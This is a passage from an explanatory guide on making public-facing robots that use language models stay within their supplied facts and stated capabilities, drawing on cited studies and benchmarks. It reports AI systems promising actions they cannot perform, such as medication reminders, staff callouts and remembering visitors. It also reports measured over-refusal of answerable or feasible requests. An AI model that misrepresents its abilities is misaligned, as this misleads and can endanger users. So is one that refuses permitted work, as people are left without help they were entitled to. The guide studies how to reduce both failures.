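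A good answer can also lead to a question nobody prepared for. Axelsson and colleagues describe a robot in the wine aisle of a supermarket, with a poster advertising its wine advice. The robot used information such as price, ingredients and type of wine to recommend a bottle to one customer, who then asked where to find it. The robot could give only the general category of wine, which left two shelves to search. The frustrated customer ignored the recommendation and chose a wine alone.

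What the robot told the customer was true, but it had no data on where the bottles stood. Axelsson and colleagues conclude that customers expect a robot that can do one thing to do "the logical next thing" too. They add that a language model might phrase the robot's replies more naturally but would not help find the shelf. The model might well have invented a location. Staff can look for such gaps by reading each entry and asking what a visitor would want to know next. For the café entry, that is probably whether the café is still serving.

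### Telling the model what the robot can do

A model given a role but no capability statement may infer its abilities from the role. Lee suggests that this explains the false offers of help in the library and bar scenarios, where a real assistant could call security and the model writes as if it could too.

*Rapid Integration of LLMs in Healthcare Raises Ethical Concerns* reports a serious failure in a commercial elderly-care app that connected a Pepper robot to ChatGPT. The app had no reminder function, but when testers asked in German for a medication reminder, using five different wordings, the robot confirmed one in all 154 completed attempts.

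In another 28 completed conversations, the testers opened with a general question such as "Who are you?" The robot confirmed a reminder every time, and in 26 of these conversations it brought up medication unprompted. When testers could talk freely, it confirmed a reminder in 28 of 36 conversations. In those 28, it also agreed to remind them to take ibuprofen and torasemide together, without warning that the two drugs interact.

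In a pretest in August 2024, ChatGPT correctly refused reminder requests in English but accepted them in German, and it gave similar answers in French, Spanish and Mandarin. Newer models may behave differently, but an operator should still test the robot's claims about itself in every language it speaks.

The small-talk robot in *See You Later, Alligator* was an arm that fetched pipes for an assembly task. Its prompt gave it a few fun facts about itself and invited it to add more. It told one participant that it was "likely" the robot they had seen elsewhere, then added that it was often around there, although it had no information about its location.

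The care app needed either a clear statement that it could not set reminders or a real reminder function, which older rule-based software could easily provide. The small-talk robot's designers could have kept the fun facts, removed the instruction to add to them, and told the model where the robot was.

A capability statement for the imaginary front desk might read:

> You are a talking robot at the museum's front desk. You receive visitors' words as text from a speech recogniser, which makes mistakes. The robot has a camera, but you receive no pictures from it, so you cannot see visitors or anything they point at. You cannot leave the desk, contact anyone, or do anything after the conversation ends. You do not remember earlier visitors. If someone asks for any of these things, tell them you cannot do it and that the staff at the ticket desk may be able to help.

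Some of this information already exists in technical files. *Extracting Semantics* (2026) uses a language model to extract facts about a robot's sensors and grippers from its URDF file, a standard description of the robot's body. But a camera listed in that file doesn't mean the conversational model receives pictures. The person who connected the parts has to specify whether it does.

### The eight-part template

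Ashok and colleagues reviewed what the prompts specified in ten published studies of robots with language models, then proposed a template with eight components. The table shows how many of the prompts covered each component, with an example of what the front-desk robot might need.

| Component | Prompts covering it (of 10) | At the front desk |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 9 | A polite museum robot |
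| Capability boundary | 0 | Receives no camera pictures |
| Transparency | 0 | Tells visitors that a language model writes its answers |
| Task | 6 | Answers questions about the building and exhibits |
| Expectation and failure protocol | 5 | Sends visitors to staff when information is missing |
| Privacy | 2 | Does not ask for names |
| User adaptation | 3 | Uses short sentences with children |
| Ethical red lines | 3 | Gives no medical advice |

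None of the ten prompts in the review described the robot's body or the limits of its sensing and systems, which suggests that researchers put more effort into a robot's character than into its limits. The review used a selected sample, so other prompts may include such descriptions. The prompt in *Next-Gen Museum Guides*, for example, had a part on the robot's identity and abilities.

Ashok and colleagues offer the template as an aid to designing and reporting prompts. They surveyed 27 experts in human-robot interaction, who broadly shared their worries about hallucination and deception. But the researchers did not compare robots with and without the template, so there is no direct evidence that the full template reduces false claims.

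### Evidence that stating limits helps

The closest test of a capability statement used text assistants. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, wrote or collected 293 requests for the assistant to do something later, such as send a reminder, call back, or remember an allergy. A response failed if it promised something the assistant could not do, claimed an action that had not happened, or promised a possible action without using the necessary tool. Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses when they had no tools and the prompt did not state their limits.

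The team then added a short paragraph telling the model that it ran only when the user sent a message, could not act between messages or afterwards, did not remember past conversations, and could not contact anyone. The failure rate fell to 25.0%.

A "capability card" that also gave instructions worked better, lowering the failure rate by 40.6 percentage points to about 5%. The card prohibited promises of later action unless a tool had already arranged it. For impossible requests, the instruction was to "say so plainly and help with what you can do now". The front-desk statement above also ends with an instruction. Even with the card, more than a quarter of responses to memory requests included a promise to remember.

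The card also has a drawback when the assistant has useful abilities. With a scheduling tool available, the card lowered the failure rate by only 4.4 points and raised the rate of refusing feasible requests by 8.8 points. The plain facts barely changed the failure rate in that case. If a robot can print a map, staff should check that its capability statement hasn't made it refuse to print one.

These figures come from an automated judge that tended to mark acceptable replies as failures. A cautious correction puts the original rate at 31.5% or more. The same judge scored every version, so the improvements are more reliable than the absolute rates.

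The benefit also depends on the model. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of responses with no stated limits and in 1.7% when given the facts, although it also judged the responses. A museum with a strong model may gain little on simple requests for reminders. However, Lee found very high rates of false offers from strong models when two people were arguing, so good results on reminders don't make a statement of limits unnecessary. Lee recommends stating limits but did not test this.

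A service role adds the risk that a model will promise action by other people. When Tang and colleagues cast the models as customer support for a utility company, the failure rate was lower, at 30.6%, but 27.3% of the promises committed a colleague or team to act, compared with 1.3% for a general assistant. A front-desk robot may similarly tell a visitor that someone is on the way, so the statement in its context should rule out contacting staff.

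Giving the model a person to hand over to doesn't reliably prevent such claims. In one of Lee's scenarios, which involved a passenger with a coffee burn, false claims fell from 33% to 0% for Llama and from 95% to 35% for Qwen when a cabin-crew member joined the conversation, but rose from 0% to 100% for Grok. An operator needs to test the exact model and statement together.

### How much the robot should chat

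A robot with a narrow role needs fewer sources and gives staff less to check. In *Robot-Wearable Conversation Hand-off for Navigation*, Szabó, Visuri and colleagues (2026) limited a Pepper guide to greetings, directions and moving the conversation to a smartwatch. They followed advice from Gunson and colleagues' earlier study of a university host robot, which recommended putting relevant information first, offering open-ended chat only on request, and choosing topics that suit a public place, where people are less willing to share personal preferences.

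People can find a robot pointless if what it can talk about is too narrow. *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material* (2025) mentions a major European art museum whose chatbot played a historical artist. To prevent hallucination, the museum tied the chatbot so closely to retrieved text that it could answer only a small range of questions. An influential art critic called the conversations "profoundly meaningless". This is one critic's view of a chatbot meant to have a personality. A visitor asking a robot where the lift is will probably be less disappointed by a short answer.

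Chat also has measurable benefits. In *See You Later, Alligator*, the 29 people who worked with the chatty arm reported much more rapport with it than the 29 who worked with a purely functional one. They also took longer to finish, although they spent no more time actively working. Seventeen of them asked the robot a total of 99 questions of their own. These questions show interest, but they also give the model more chances to invent personal details about the robot.

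For most front desks, a reasonable compromise is to allow small talk that needs no facts. The robot can return a greeting or tell a joke. If a visitor asks about its favourite food, it can say it doesn't eat instead of inventing a preference. Staff can prepare answers about its name, maker and purpose, since Andrea's logs show that people will ask about these even if the operator doesn't want a chatty robot.

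### What to keep and clear between visitors

The model needs the recent dialogue to understand a question such as "And how do I get there?" RoboCafé's software sent the latest 20 turns. Andrea's software sent the whole history, which exceeded the model's input limit 63 times. When this happened, the robot said it had a glitch and needed a moment to sort its circuits, but it didn't work again until someone cleared the history by hand.

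Deciding when one conversation has ended is harder. RoboCafé used a depth camera to detect whether anyone was standing in front of it, and ignored speech when nobody was visible. It closed the conversation shortly after a customer whose order was ready had left. The designers planned for one main customer per order, but people came in changing groups and placed orders back to back. Pineda and colleagues concluded that a robot must establish who is present, which earlier context belongs to whom, and where each interaction begins and ends.

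A front desk has no orders to mark where one visitor's conversation ends and the next begins. Its software could clear the history after a short period with nobody present, but a presence sensor may register no gap if the next person in a queue steps forward at once. A large "New visitor" button would help. When in doubt, it is better to clear too early and risk making the visitor repeat a question, because clearing too late can leave a stranger's private remarks or an answer the model invented earlier in its context.

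RoboCafé deliberately stored a summary of each customer's conversations under their email address. The team avoided face recognition because of concerns about consent and data storage. But the email addresses proved unreliable, so the researchers had to use video to work out who had returned.

In *Not Forgotten*, Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026) make the best case for remembering personal details. They asked people for six, such as a favourite comfort food, and a week later showed them two videos of the robot head Kim. In one, Kim used the details, for instance by suggesting ramen. In the other, it gave generic replies, such as suggesting pizza. The 43 participants rated Kim as more sociable when it remembered (a medium-sized effect) but no more disturbing.

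These participants had supplied the details for a study and watched recordings. A visitor might react differently to a robot repeating private details in front of a queue. The team also cites concerns that a machine's complete recall can feel like surveillance. That risk may be worth taking with a companion robot at home. It usually isn't at a museum desk, where many people stop once for a few minutes, so the museum should delete each visitor's history from the model's context.

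### Ten questions at the front desk

Suppose the staff of the imaginary museum collect these ten questions and compare them with the one-page sheet.

| Visitor's question | Group | What the sheet has | What staff should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the tide-predicting machine do? | Fixed fact | A short description | Nothing |
| Where are the toilets? | Fixed fact | Nothing | New text: location and step-free route |
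| How much is a ticket? | Fixed fact | Nothing | New text from the ticket office, with a review date |
| When did the museum get the lighthouse lens? | Fixed fact | A description, but no date | New text from the curator |
| When do you close today? | Live fact | Usual hours only | New text each morning from the duty manager |
| Are both lifts working? | Live fact | Their location only | Planned refusal until there is a live feed |
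| Can you see me? | The robot itself | Nothing | New text: the capability statement |
| Can you remind me when it's four o'clock? | The robot itself | Nothing | New text: the capability statement |
| How are you? | Small talk | Nothing | New text: guidance for brief, friendly replies |
| Which hotel nearby is good? | Out of scope | Nothing | Planned refusal, with directions to the tourist office |

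Seven of the ten need new text, most of it only a sentence or two. Staff should sort questions by how the answer can change rather than by subject. For example, a question about closing time may need live information about today, even though the usual hours are fixed.

If the curator doesn't know when the lens arrived, the sheet should record that the date is unknown, because the model may invent a date if the description omits it. The robot should decline the hotel question because, although the model may well have learned the names of good hotels nearby, nobody at the museum is responsible for checking whether they are still open.

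## Instructing the model to stay within the context

Even with a complete sheet, the model can still say things that aren't on it. The model behind the front-desk robot may well have learned the names of nearby hotels, and a list of opening hours contains no instruction to leave them out. The usual remedy is an instruction in the prompt to answer only from the supplied information. It is easy to add and often helps, though how much depends on the wording, the model and the question.

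### A weak and a strong instruction

A museum's first attempt might look like this:

> You are a friendly, knowledgeable museum guide. Use the information below to answer visitors' questions. Do not make anything up.

This prompt tells the model to use the sheet but doesn't limit it to the sheet. The ban on making things up doesn't clearly cover hotel names the model learned in training, since those hotels may be real. The prompt also doesn't tell the model how to respond when the sheet has no answer, and a "knowledgeable" guide would normally have an answer.

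A stronger version says which text counts as the source, what to do when that text is silent, and when the model may use general knowledge:

> Your only source of facts about this museum and this robot is the text between "SHEET BEGINS" and "SHEET ENDS". What visitors tell you and what you said earlier are not sources. If the sheet answers the question, answer in one or two sentences and add no further details. You may state what follows directly from the sheet, for example that the museum is closed at 18:00. If the sheet answers only part of the question, give that part and say what you have no information about. If it doesn't answer any part, say: "I don't have information about that. The staff at the ticket desk can help you." Do not guess, and do not describe what is usual in other museums. You may use general knowledge to explain the history or science behind an exhibit, if you first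 say that it does not come from the museum. Never use it for times, prices, routes, access, health, safety or this museum's own history. You may exchange greetings and tell jokes.

The capability statement would go inside the sheet. Excluding the conversation as a source is meant to stop the model from confirming a visitor's guess about where the toilets are, or from building on a location it invented in an earlier answer.

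The operator decides whether to allow general knowledge. The permission above lets the robot say that Fresnel was French, but the model then has to decide for each question whether the permission applies. A question about when the museum acquired its Fresnel lens is borderline. A hospital should probably delete the paragraph that gives this permission. Nobody has tested this exact wording, but researchers have tested several of its parts.

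### Naming the source: the "Jodie" prompt

An early test came from a project that put a robot in a hospital memory clinic. Addlesee (2024), in *Grounding LLMs to In-prompt Instructions*, took 50 questions that people had asked the robot and wrote a 600-word passage, about an invented hospital, that answered them all. A second 600-word passage came from paywalled financial analyses, with another 50 questions written to fit it. The models answered within ten days of the analyses' publication, so they could not have seen either text in training. In each set, 70% of the answers appeared word for word in the passage. The rest needed a small step of reasoning, such as working out the time left until an appointment.

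Addlesee compared four prompts. The basic prompt gave the passage and then the question. The "Jodie" prompt presented the passage as a quotation from Jodie W. Jenkins, an invented person, and told the model to answer according to her. The other two kept the quotation but told the model to answer according to a different source, either Wikipedia or an "expert" organisation (UnitedHealth for the hospital, Bloomberg for finance).

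The idea came from earlier work in which the phrase "according to Wikipedia" made models keep closer to the Wikipedia text they were trained on. A model has learned nothing about what Jodie W. Jenkins thinks, so it can only use the passage.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the seven models. The last two columns are from a further experiment, in which the hospital information took the form of a knowledge graph.

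| Model | Hospital text, basic | Hospital text, Jodie | Finance text, basic | Finance text, Jodie | Hospital graph, basic | Hospital graph, Jodie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 98 | 74 | 82 | 84 | 88 |
| Llama-2-7b | 56 | 84 | 68 | 76 | 30 | 46 |
| Llama-2-13b | 60 | 60 | 68 | 74 | 46 | 52 |
| Llama-2-70b | 64 | 82 | 64 | 80 | 62 | 66 |
| Vicuna-13b v1.5 | 70 | 74 | 46 | 70 | 44 | 46 |

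Each of the 50 questions counts for two percentage points, so Llama-2-7b got 14 more hospital questions right with the Jodie prompt than with the basic prompt, and GPT-4 got two more. No model did worse with the Jodie prompt on either text, and the average gain was 10 percentage points for the hospital text and 14 for the finance text.

The two prompts that named another source scored lower than the Jodie prompt every time, so naming the right source seems to matter, but it doesn't explain all of the improvement. Llama-2-7b rose from 56% to 72% on the hospital questions when told to answer according to UnitedHealth, and to 74% with Wikipedia. More than half of its improvement therefore appeared even when the prompt named the wrong source.

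In one of the hospital questions, a patient asks about driving home. The passage says only that the patient will be given an aspirin and cannot drive because of drowsiness. With the basic prompt, Llama-2-13b added that the patient should not drive for at least 24 hours. With the expert prompt, it said 8 hours, and with the Jodie prompt, it gave no figure.

Addlesee also scored each answer with QUIP, the share of the answer's short character sequences that also occur in the source passage. With the Jodie prompt, the score rose from 44.1 to 58.7 for Llama-2-70b on the hospital text, but fell from 48.5 to 41.2 for Llama-2-13b, whose accuracy stayed the same. QUIP is a crude guide to grounding because it penalises faithful paraphrases, while a sentence copied from the source with one invented number added would lose very little.

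Every model in the table did worse with the knowledge graph than with the text, even though each received only the relevant part of the graph. Two weaker models, Dolly and an older Vicuna, got no questions right. Questions about directions were the hardest for most models, because answering them required following links from one place to the next. Llama-2-70b answered a third of these correctly with the Jodie prompt, compared with 77% of the questions about the café.

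Models also had difficulty with facts that were stored indirectly. To say whether smoking was allowed in the courtyard, a model had to find that the courtyard belonged to the class "Outside" and that this class allowed smoking. Addlesee recommends attaching each fact directly to the place it concerns, even if that means repeating it. The same advice applies to a museum's sheet, where staff can write out each route in full.

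The experiment's main limitation is that every scored question had an answer in the passage. It shows that naming the source helps a model use it, but not that the model will decline to answer when the source doesn't contain the answer. Addlesee also informally tested some questions that the supplied context didn't answer. In the hospital setting, the models did not answer "What is my age?" or "Where is the radiology department?", but they still answered trivia questions and requests for jokes.

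Addlesee also put a false waiting time of three hours in the aspirin prompt, and the model gave it as an answer. A visitor could do something similar by saying something false in conversation, which is another reason to clear the history between visitors.

The clinic's robot, ARI, used the Jodie prompt in service. In *Multi-party Multimodal Conversations Between Patients, Their Companions, and a Social Robot*, Addlesee, Cherakara and colleagues (2024) report that they also stated in the prompt that the robot was not qualified to give medical advice and had no access to patients' records. On a set of 100 questions about the hospital, the robot gave a wrong answer or none 11.5% of the time, compared with 29.2% for its previous system. The team had also replaced most of the old dialogue software with a language model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the prompt alone.

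They deliberately let ARI tell jokes and run quizzes from general knowledge, because patients spend much of a stressful day waiting. They also give an example of how using general knowledge can cause harm. When someone says "We are hungry", the robot gives directions to the café and adds that they should fast before their visit. The prompt contained nothing about fasting, so a patient could go hungry for no reason. A reply like this is hard for a listener to doubt because the directions are correct.

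### What happens when the sheet has no answer

Instructing models to use only the supplied facts suppresses much of their other knowledge. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, asked six models 125 questions about public facts. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a smaller model from each company. An automatic scorer rated each answer from 0 to 1 by how well its words matched the correct answer.

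The models averaged 0.299 when they were given no facts and told to answer to the best of their knowledge. The average fell to 0.035 when the prompt told them to answer using only the provided facts and then stated that no facts were available. Another wording of the strict instruction lowered it to 0.019.

An empty source is easy to recognise, but a museum's sheet is full of facts even when none of them answer the question. Canedo came closer to that case by giving the models facts that belonged to a different question. With the strict instruction, the models scored 0.005, so they had almost entirely stopped giving correct answers from memory. The score doesn't show how often they declined, because a refusal and an invented answer both score about zero.

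Strictness also hurts performance when the source is incomplete. On the 43 harder questions, the supplied facts contained the answer in only 16 cases. Models confined to those facts averaged 0.270, while models answering from memory without any facts averaged 0.427. A strict robot will therefore sometimes withhold a correct answer about a well-documented subject, but this isn't a concern for local details such as the location of this museum's toilets, which the model has no useful memory of.

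Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, more directly measured whether models decline to answer. They inserted invented facts into condensed text from Balzac's novels and gave four models quizzes of 30 questions, some of which the text did not answer. The standard prompt asked for the most logical answer that the story supported. The other prompt also told the model to say that the information was not mentioned if the story did not mention it, even implicitly, and ended with "Don't make it up."

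The table shows how often, in per cent, the models avoided inventing an answer when the text had none, and how often they found a fact that the text stated outright.

| Model | No invention, standard prompt | No invention, added rule | Fact found, standard prompt | Fact found, added rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 74.1 | 89.8 | 96.4 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86.7 | 91.2 | 99.4 | 98.7 |
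| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5 | 87.0 | 98.4 | 98.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2 | 82.4 | 78.7 | 78.8 |

The rule helped two of the models and did almost nothing for the other two. Even with it, the models invented answers to between 9% and 18% of the questions that the text didn't answer.

GPT-5-mini also began to decline questions that the text did answer. This happened most with very long texts. At the model's limit of 272,000 tokens, the share of stated facts it found fell from 89% to 72%. A one-page sheet is hundreds of times shorter, so a museum would probably lose far fewer correct answers. But as Ebrahimzadeh and Salili point out, a model that refused every question would get a perfect score for not inventing anything. Staff who test a new instruction should therefore include questions that the sheet answers.

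The museum robot in *NarraGuide* is the clearest case of such an instruction failing in front of visitors. The researchers say it occasionally invented answers to questions outside its knowledge base, but they give no count. They had also lowered GPT-4's temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a word other than the most likely next one.

Some of the likely reasons lie in the rest of the design. The team had prepared material on all 68 exhibits, but each prompt contained only the exhibit in front of the robot and those nearby. The supplied context would not have covered a question about a fossil at the other end of the museum, even though the team had an entry for that fossil. The prompt also told the model to ask visitors about their experience of geology, and the robot started a chat after 45 seconds of silence. Both probably drew visitors into subjects that the context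 didn't cover. Participants made an average of about 15 enquiries each about the museum in a tour of at most 20 minutes, which gave the model many chances to make mistakes.

Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more predictable, but it doesn't make them better supported. If the most likely continuation is made up, a model at low temperature will give it nearly every time. Addlesee ran Llama-2-70b at temperatures of 0.4 and 0.95 and found little difference. With the Jodie prompt, its accuracy was 82% and 80%, respectively, on the hospital questions, and 80% and 82% on the finance questions.

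### How well leading models stay within a document

Several public benchmarks now measure this ability. Each item in Google's FACTS Grounding contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction such as "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context." *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's second version, in which two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge every answer, including their own. An answer counts only if it properly addresses the request and the document supports all its factual claims.

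The same suite also tests trained-in knowledge, using short questions that models answer without a document. The table gives both scores, in per cent, for some of the 15 models.

| Model | Staying within a document | Answering from training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 |
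| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

Better trained-in knowledge doesn't necessarily make a model keep to its source better. Gemini 3 Pro had the best trained-in knowledge of all 15 models but stayed within the document less often than its predecessor. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. A museum should therefore repeat its tests before upgrading its robot to a newer model. By March 2026 the top score had risen slightly, to 76.17% for GPT-5.2, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. Developers have released stronger models since then.

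These scores probably understate how well the leading models perform. A single unsupported claim fails a long answer, and the judge models are strict. When Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 320 answers, GPT-5 rejected 27% of the answers that people had rated grounded, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 17%. Scores from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable. The first leaderboard from Google DeepMind (2024) had a top score of 83.6%, but it used different judges.

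FACTS Grounding measures whether a model adds unsupported details to a long answer. The bigger problem for a robot is that the benchmark's document always contains what the request needs, so it doesn't test a question like the one about the toilets, whose answer isn't in the document.

Vectara runs a leaderboard for summaries. Its prompt, like the strong instruction above, tells the model to use only the passage and not its own knowledge, and gives it a sentence to use when declining. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles, and a detection program estimates whether each summary contains a hallucination. In the results published when Gemini 3 Pro was new, its rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%.

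Low hallucination rates on summaries may not carry over to live questions. A model writing a summary can leave out whatever the article doesn't make clear, but a visitor at a front desk may ask about something the sheet doesn't cover. The model must then notice the gap, which summarising seldom requires. A separate Vectara leaderboard, described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, covers question answering and descriptions of structured data as well as summaries. It uses a different judging method, which Vectara's researchers developed because of the limits of existing detection methods.

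FaithEval, a benchmark from 2024, has 4,992 questions with three types of context, according to *aiXamine* (2025), which includes it in a larger set of safety tests. Some contexts don't contain the answer, and the model should say that the answer is unknown. Some contradict themselves, as a museum's sheet would if someone updated the closing time in one place and forgot another, and the model should report the conflict. The rest contradict common knowledge, and the model should follow them anyway.

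*HalluLens* (2025) summarises the results as showing that models had serious trouble keeping to the context, especially when it contradicted common knowledge. The finding about contradictions may be out of date, since newer models in Jeripity Venkata's tests readily followed false sentences. The questions without answers are the best match for a front desk, though a written passage with one question is simpler than a spoken conversation.

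### Is it just a matter of following instructions?

Fan and colleagues argue that staying within a supplied text is closely tied to the ability to follow instructions. On this view, a model that adds hotel names to its answer has failed to follow the prompt, which is little evidence of a general tendency to hallucinate. This is one reason their benchmark has models cite outside sources instead.

Good evidence supports this view. Canedo's models almost stopped answering from memory when the prompt told them to stop, and Jeripity Venkata found that naming the source to use could reverse which one a model followed. The view is also encouraging for operators, because it suggests that clear wording and a model that follows instructions better would solve much of the problem.

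A model can follow the rule "answer only from the sheet" as it interprets it and still give an answer the sheet doesn't support, because it has to judge whether the sheet contains the answer and can get that wrong. For example, if a visitor asks whether a wheelchair user can reach the tide-predicting machine, and the sheet mentions two lifts beside the main stairs, the model may say yes, although the sheet doesn't say which floor the machine is on or whether there are steps on the way. A longer prompt can also contain conflicting instructions, such as to keep a conversation going and to say nothing beyond a short text.

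Axelsson and colleagues also object that patching their transport robot's failures one by one is an unending "qualification problem", a term from AI research for the difficulty of listing every exception to a rule in advance. Passengers ask things that nobody has foreseen, so any list of forbidden subjects will have gaps.

This argument is convincing against lists of prohibitions but weaker against a general rule that permits only what the sheet supports, because such a rule also covers questions nobody expected. Most of the strong instruction above is a general rule of this kind.

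Each permission to go beyond the supplied context brings the difficulty back, however. If the robot may tell jokes, someone will ask for one about the museum's founder, and if it may explain the science behind an exhibit, someone will ask whether the beam engine is safe to touch. An operator can reduce the number of such cases by removing permissions, but this makes the robot duller. The trade-off is sensible in a hospital, though perhaps unnecessary at a hand loom exhibit.

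Even a rule without gaps only makes invented answers less likely. Suppose visitors ask the front-desk robot 100 questions a day that its sheet doesn't answer. At an error rate of 9%, roughly the lowest in Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's test, it would invent nine answers. A newer model with a short sheet may do much better, but the museum would have to measure the error rate itself rather than rely on a leaderboard. Where a wrong answer could hurt someone, such as on medication or evacuation routes, the operator shouldn't rely on the prompt alone.

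## Retrieving passages and declining when they do not answer the question

An operator who doesn't want to rely on the prompt alone can use software to retrieve text for the model and run a sufficiency check, which tests whether that text contains an answer, before the model responds. If it doesn't, the robot should decline to answer, but language models still decline much less often than they should.

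### When one sheet is enough

If everything the robot needs to know fits comfortably in the prompt, the operator should put it there and skip retrieval. The sheet at the imaginary front desk is only a page long, and a search could leave out the one line a visitor needs.

Staff can divide a longer fact sheet by area and have the software swap in the facts for each one, as in *Next-Gen Museum Guides*. This suits a robot guide that moves around, but every version should say where the toilets, lifts and exits are, because visitors ask about those everywhere.

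Retrieval becomes worthwhile when the source material is long, as with the 226 documents behind the exhibition assistant in Warsaw. Some models accept that much text in one prompt, but Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a survey of retrieval systems, that models often overlook relevant facts in the middle of a long input.

### From a spoken question to a few passages

Before the robot meets any visitors, software splits the documents into passages, often about a paragraph long. A careless split can separate a heading from its text. If "Lighthouse lens" ends one passage and "It weighs two tonnes" begins the next, a model given only the second passage can't identify what weighs two tonnes.

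An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The same model converts a visitor's question, and the software compares the resulting list with those of the passages. A common measure of similarity treats the lists as vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. The software can therefore match "Where can I get a coffee?" to an entry on the café that never mentions coffee.

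A follow-up question needs rewriting before the search. Suppose the robot has explained what the lighthouse lens was for and mentioned the tide-predicting machine beside it, and the visitor asks, "And that one?", which matches nothing in the store. A language model can use the recent dialogue to rewrite the question as "What was the tide-predicting machine for?" But if the visitor was actually pointing at the hand loom, the robot will give a well-supported answer about the wrong object. Naming the object in the reply lets the visitor notice the mistake.

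The software ranks the passages and sends the best few to the model. Sending more passages helps only up to a point. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how often the retrieved text contained enough to answer the question. Raising the limit on retrieved text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens helped modestly, and raising it to 10,000 made almost no further difference.

Every search has a best match, even when the store contains nothing on the subject, so many systems also set a cut-off score below which the robot declines. Baidya (2026), in *PassiveQA*, proposes a score that combines four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

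*score = similarity × coverage × (1 − ambiguity) × (1 − conflict)*

Similarity is the best passage's match with the question, and coverage is the share of the question's words that appear in the retrieved passages. Ambiguity rises with signs such as a pronoun that refers to nothing or a question of four words or fewer. Conflict rises when the passages differ widely from one another. One bad value lowers the whole score. With a similarity of 0.9, coverage of 0.8, and ambiguity and conflict of 0.1 each, the score is 0.58, but it falls to 0.15 if coverage falls to 0.2.

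Some of these signals suit typed questions better than speech. "Toilets?" is a single word but clear, and "Where's the loo?" shares no useful word with an entry that says "toilets". An operator who uses such a score should set the cut-off using real transcripts from the robot.

### Why a relevant passage may not answer the question

Embeddings show whether two texts are about the same subject, but not whether one answers the other. For example, when a visitor asks whether the café has gluten-free cake, the search finds the café entry. This is the most relevant text in the store, but it contains only the café's location on the ground floor.

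A passage can also be insufficient in less obvious ways. Joren and colleagues give the example of a text in which Ali lives in Paris. A reader can't tell which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. A passage may also lack one of several facts that a question requires. Joren and colleagues' checker classified the text as insufficient for 55.4% of the questions in Musique, a standard question set that supplies 20 snippets of text with each question.

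Improving the search doesn't necessarily reduce hallucination. When Baidya upgraded a basic retrieval system with better splitting, a second ranking step and a self-review step for the model, the hallucination rate rose from 42.7% to 51.7%. Baidya attributes the rise to the better search finding more plausible-looking passages, which make the model more likely to answer.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found a similar trade-off in nine models. They tested the models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Letting the models search Wikipedia raised their average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

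Six models declined to answer about 90% of the time or more when all the relevant evidence the search found indicated that a question had no answer, but only 16% to 20% of the time when all of it seemed to support some answer. Documents rarely record what nobody knows, so only 13% to 22% of those retrieved indicated that a question had no answer. Xie and colleagues added ten such documents per question to the store, but the rate of declining rose by only 3.6 percentage points, perhaps because the search ranked the added documents too low.

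A museum with a one-page sheet doesn't have that ranking problem, so a line such as "The museum has no information on allergens in the café's food" will always reach the model. This is another reason to record what is unknown, as with the lens's arrival date. No one has tested such lines on a robot, but each adds only a sentence to the sheet.

### Checking whether the text is sufficient

Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be true, so software can apply the test without knowing the right answer. The drawback is that a passage with an out-of-date closing time will pass.

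The software checks the passages by sending them to a language model with the question and asking only whether they are sufficient to answer it. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases when its prompt included one worked example, and on 87% without the example. FLAMe, a smaller model, reached 88%. Model size matters for a robot because every extra call to a model lengthens the pause before the robot speaks.

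In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is welcome because the text let the models answer more questions. But when the text was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

The models also gave correct answers to between 35% and 62% of the questions for which the text was insufficient. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these to knowledge from training, and some to luck on questions with only two possible answers. They therefore advise against declining whenever the check finds the text insufficient. They instead combine the result of the check with the model's estimate of its chance of being right, and have the model decline when the combined score is too low. Among the questions the models answered, this increased the share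 of correct answers by 2% to 10%.

That advice suits a general assistant better than a front-desk robot. The model can only guess at local facts, so the robot should decline whenever the check fails. The combined score makes more sense where the operator allows answers from general knowledge, such as the history of lighthouses.

The check can also make a robot decline far too often. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues compared several methods on GPT-5.1 in *Twin Worlds* (2026). The table shows what percentage of questions the model declined when the supplied text didn't answer them, and what percentage it declined from a different set that it could have answered.

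| Method | Declined unanswerable questions | Declined answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| Prompt that encourages declining | 38.7 | 5.8 |
| Sufficiency check | 70.7 | 49.6 |
| Twin Worlds | 70.1 | 0.5 |

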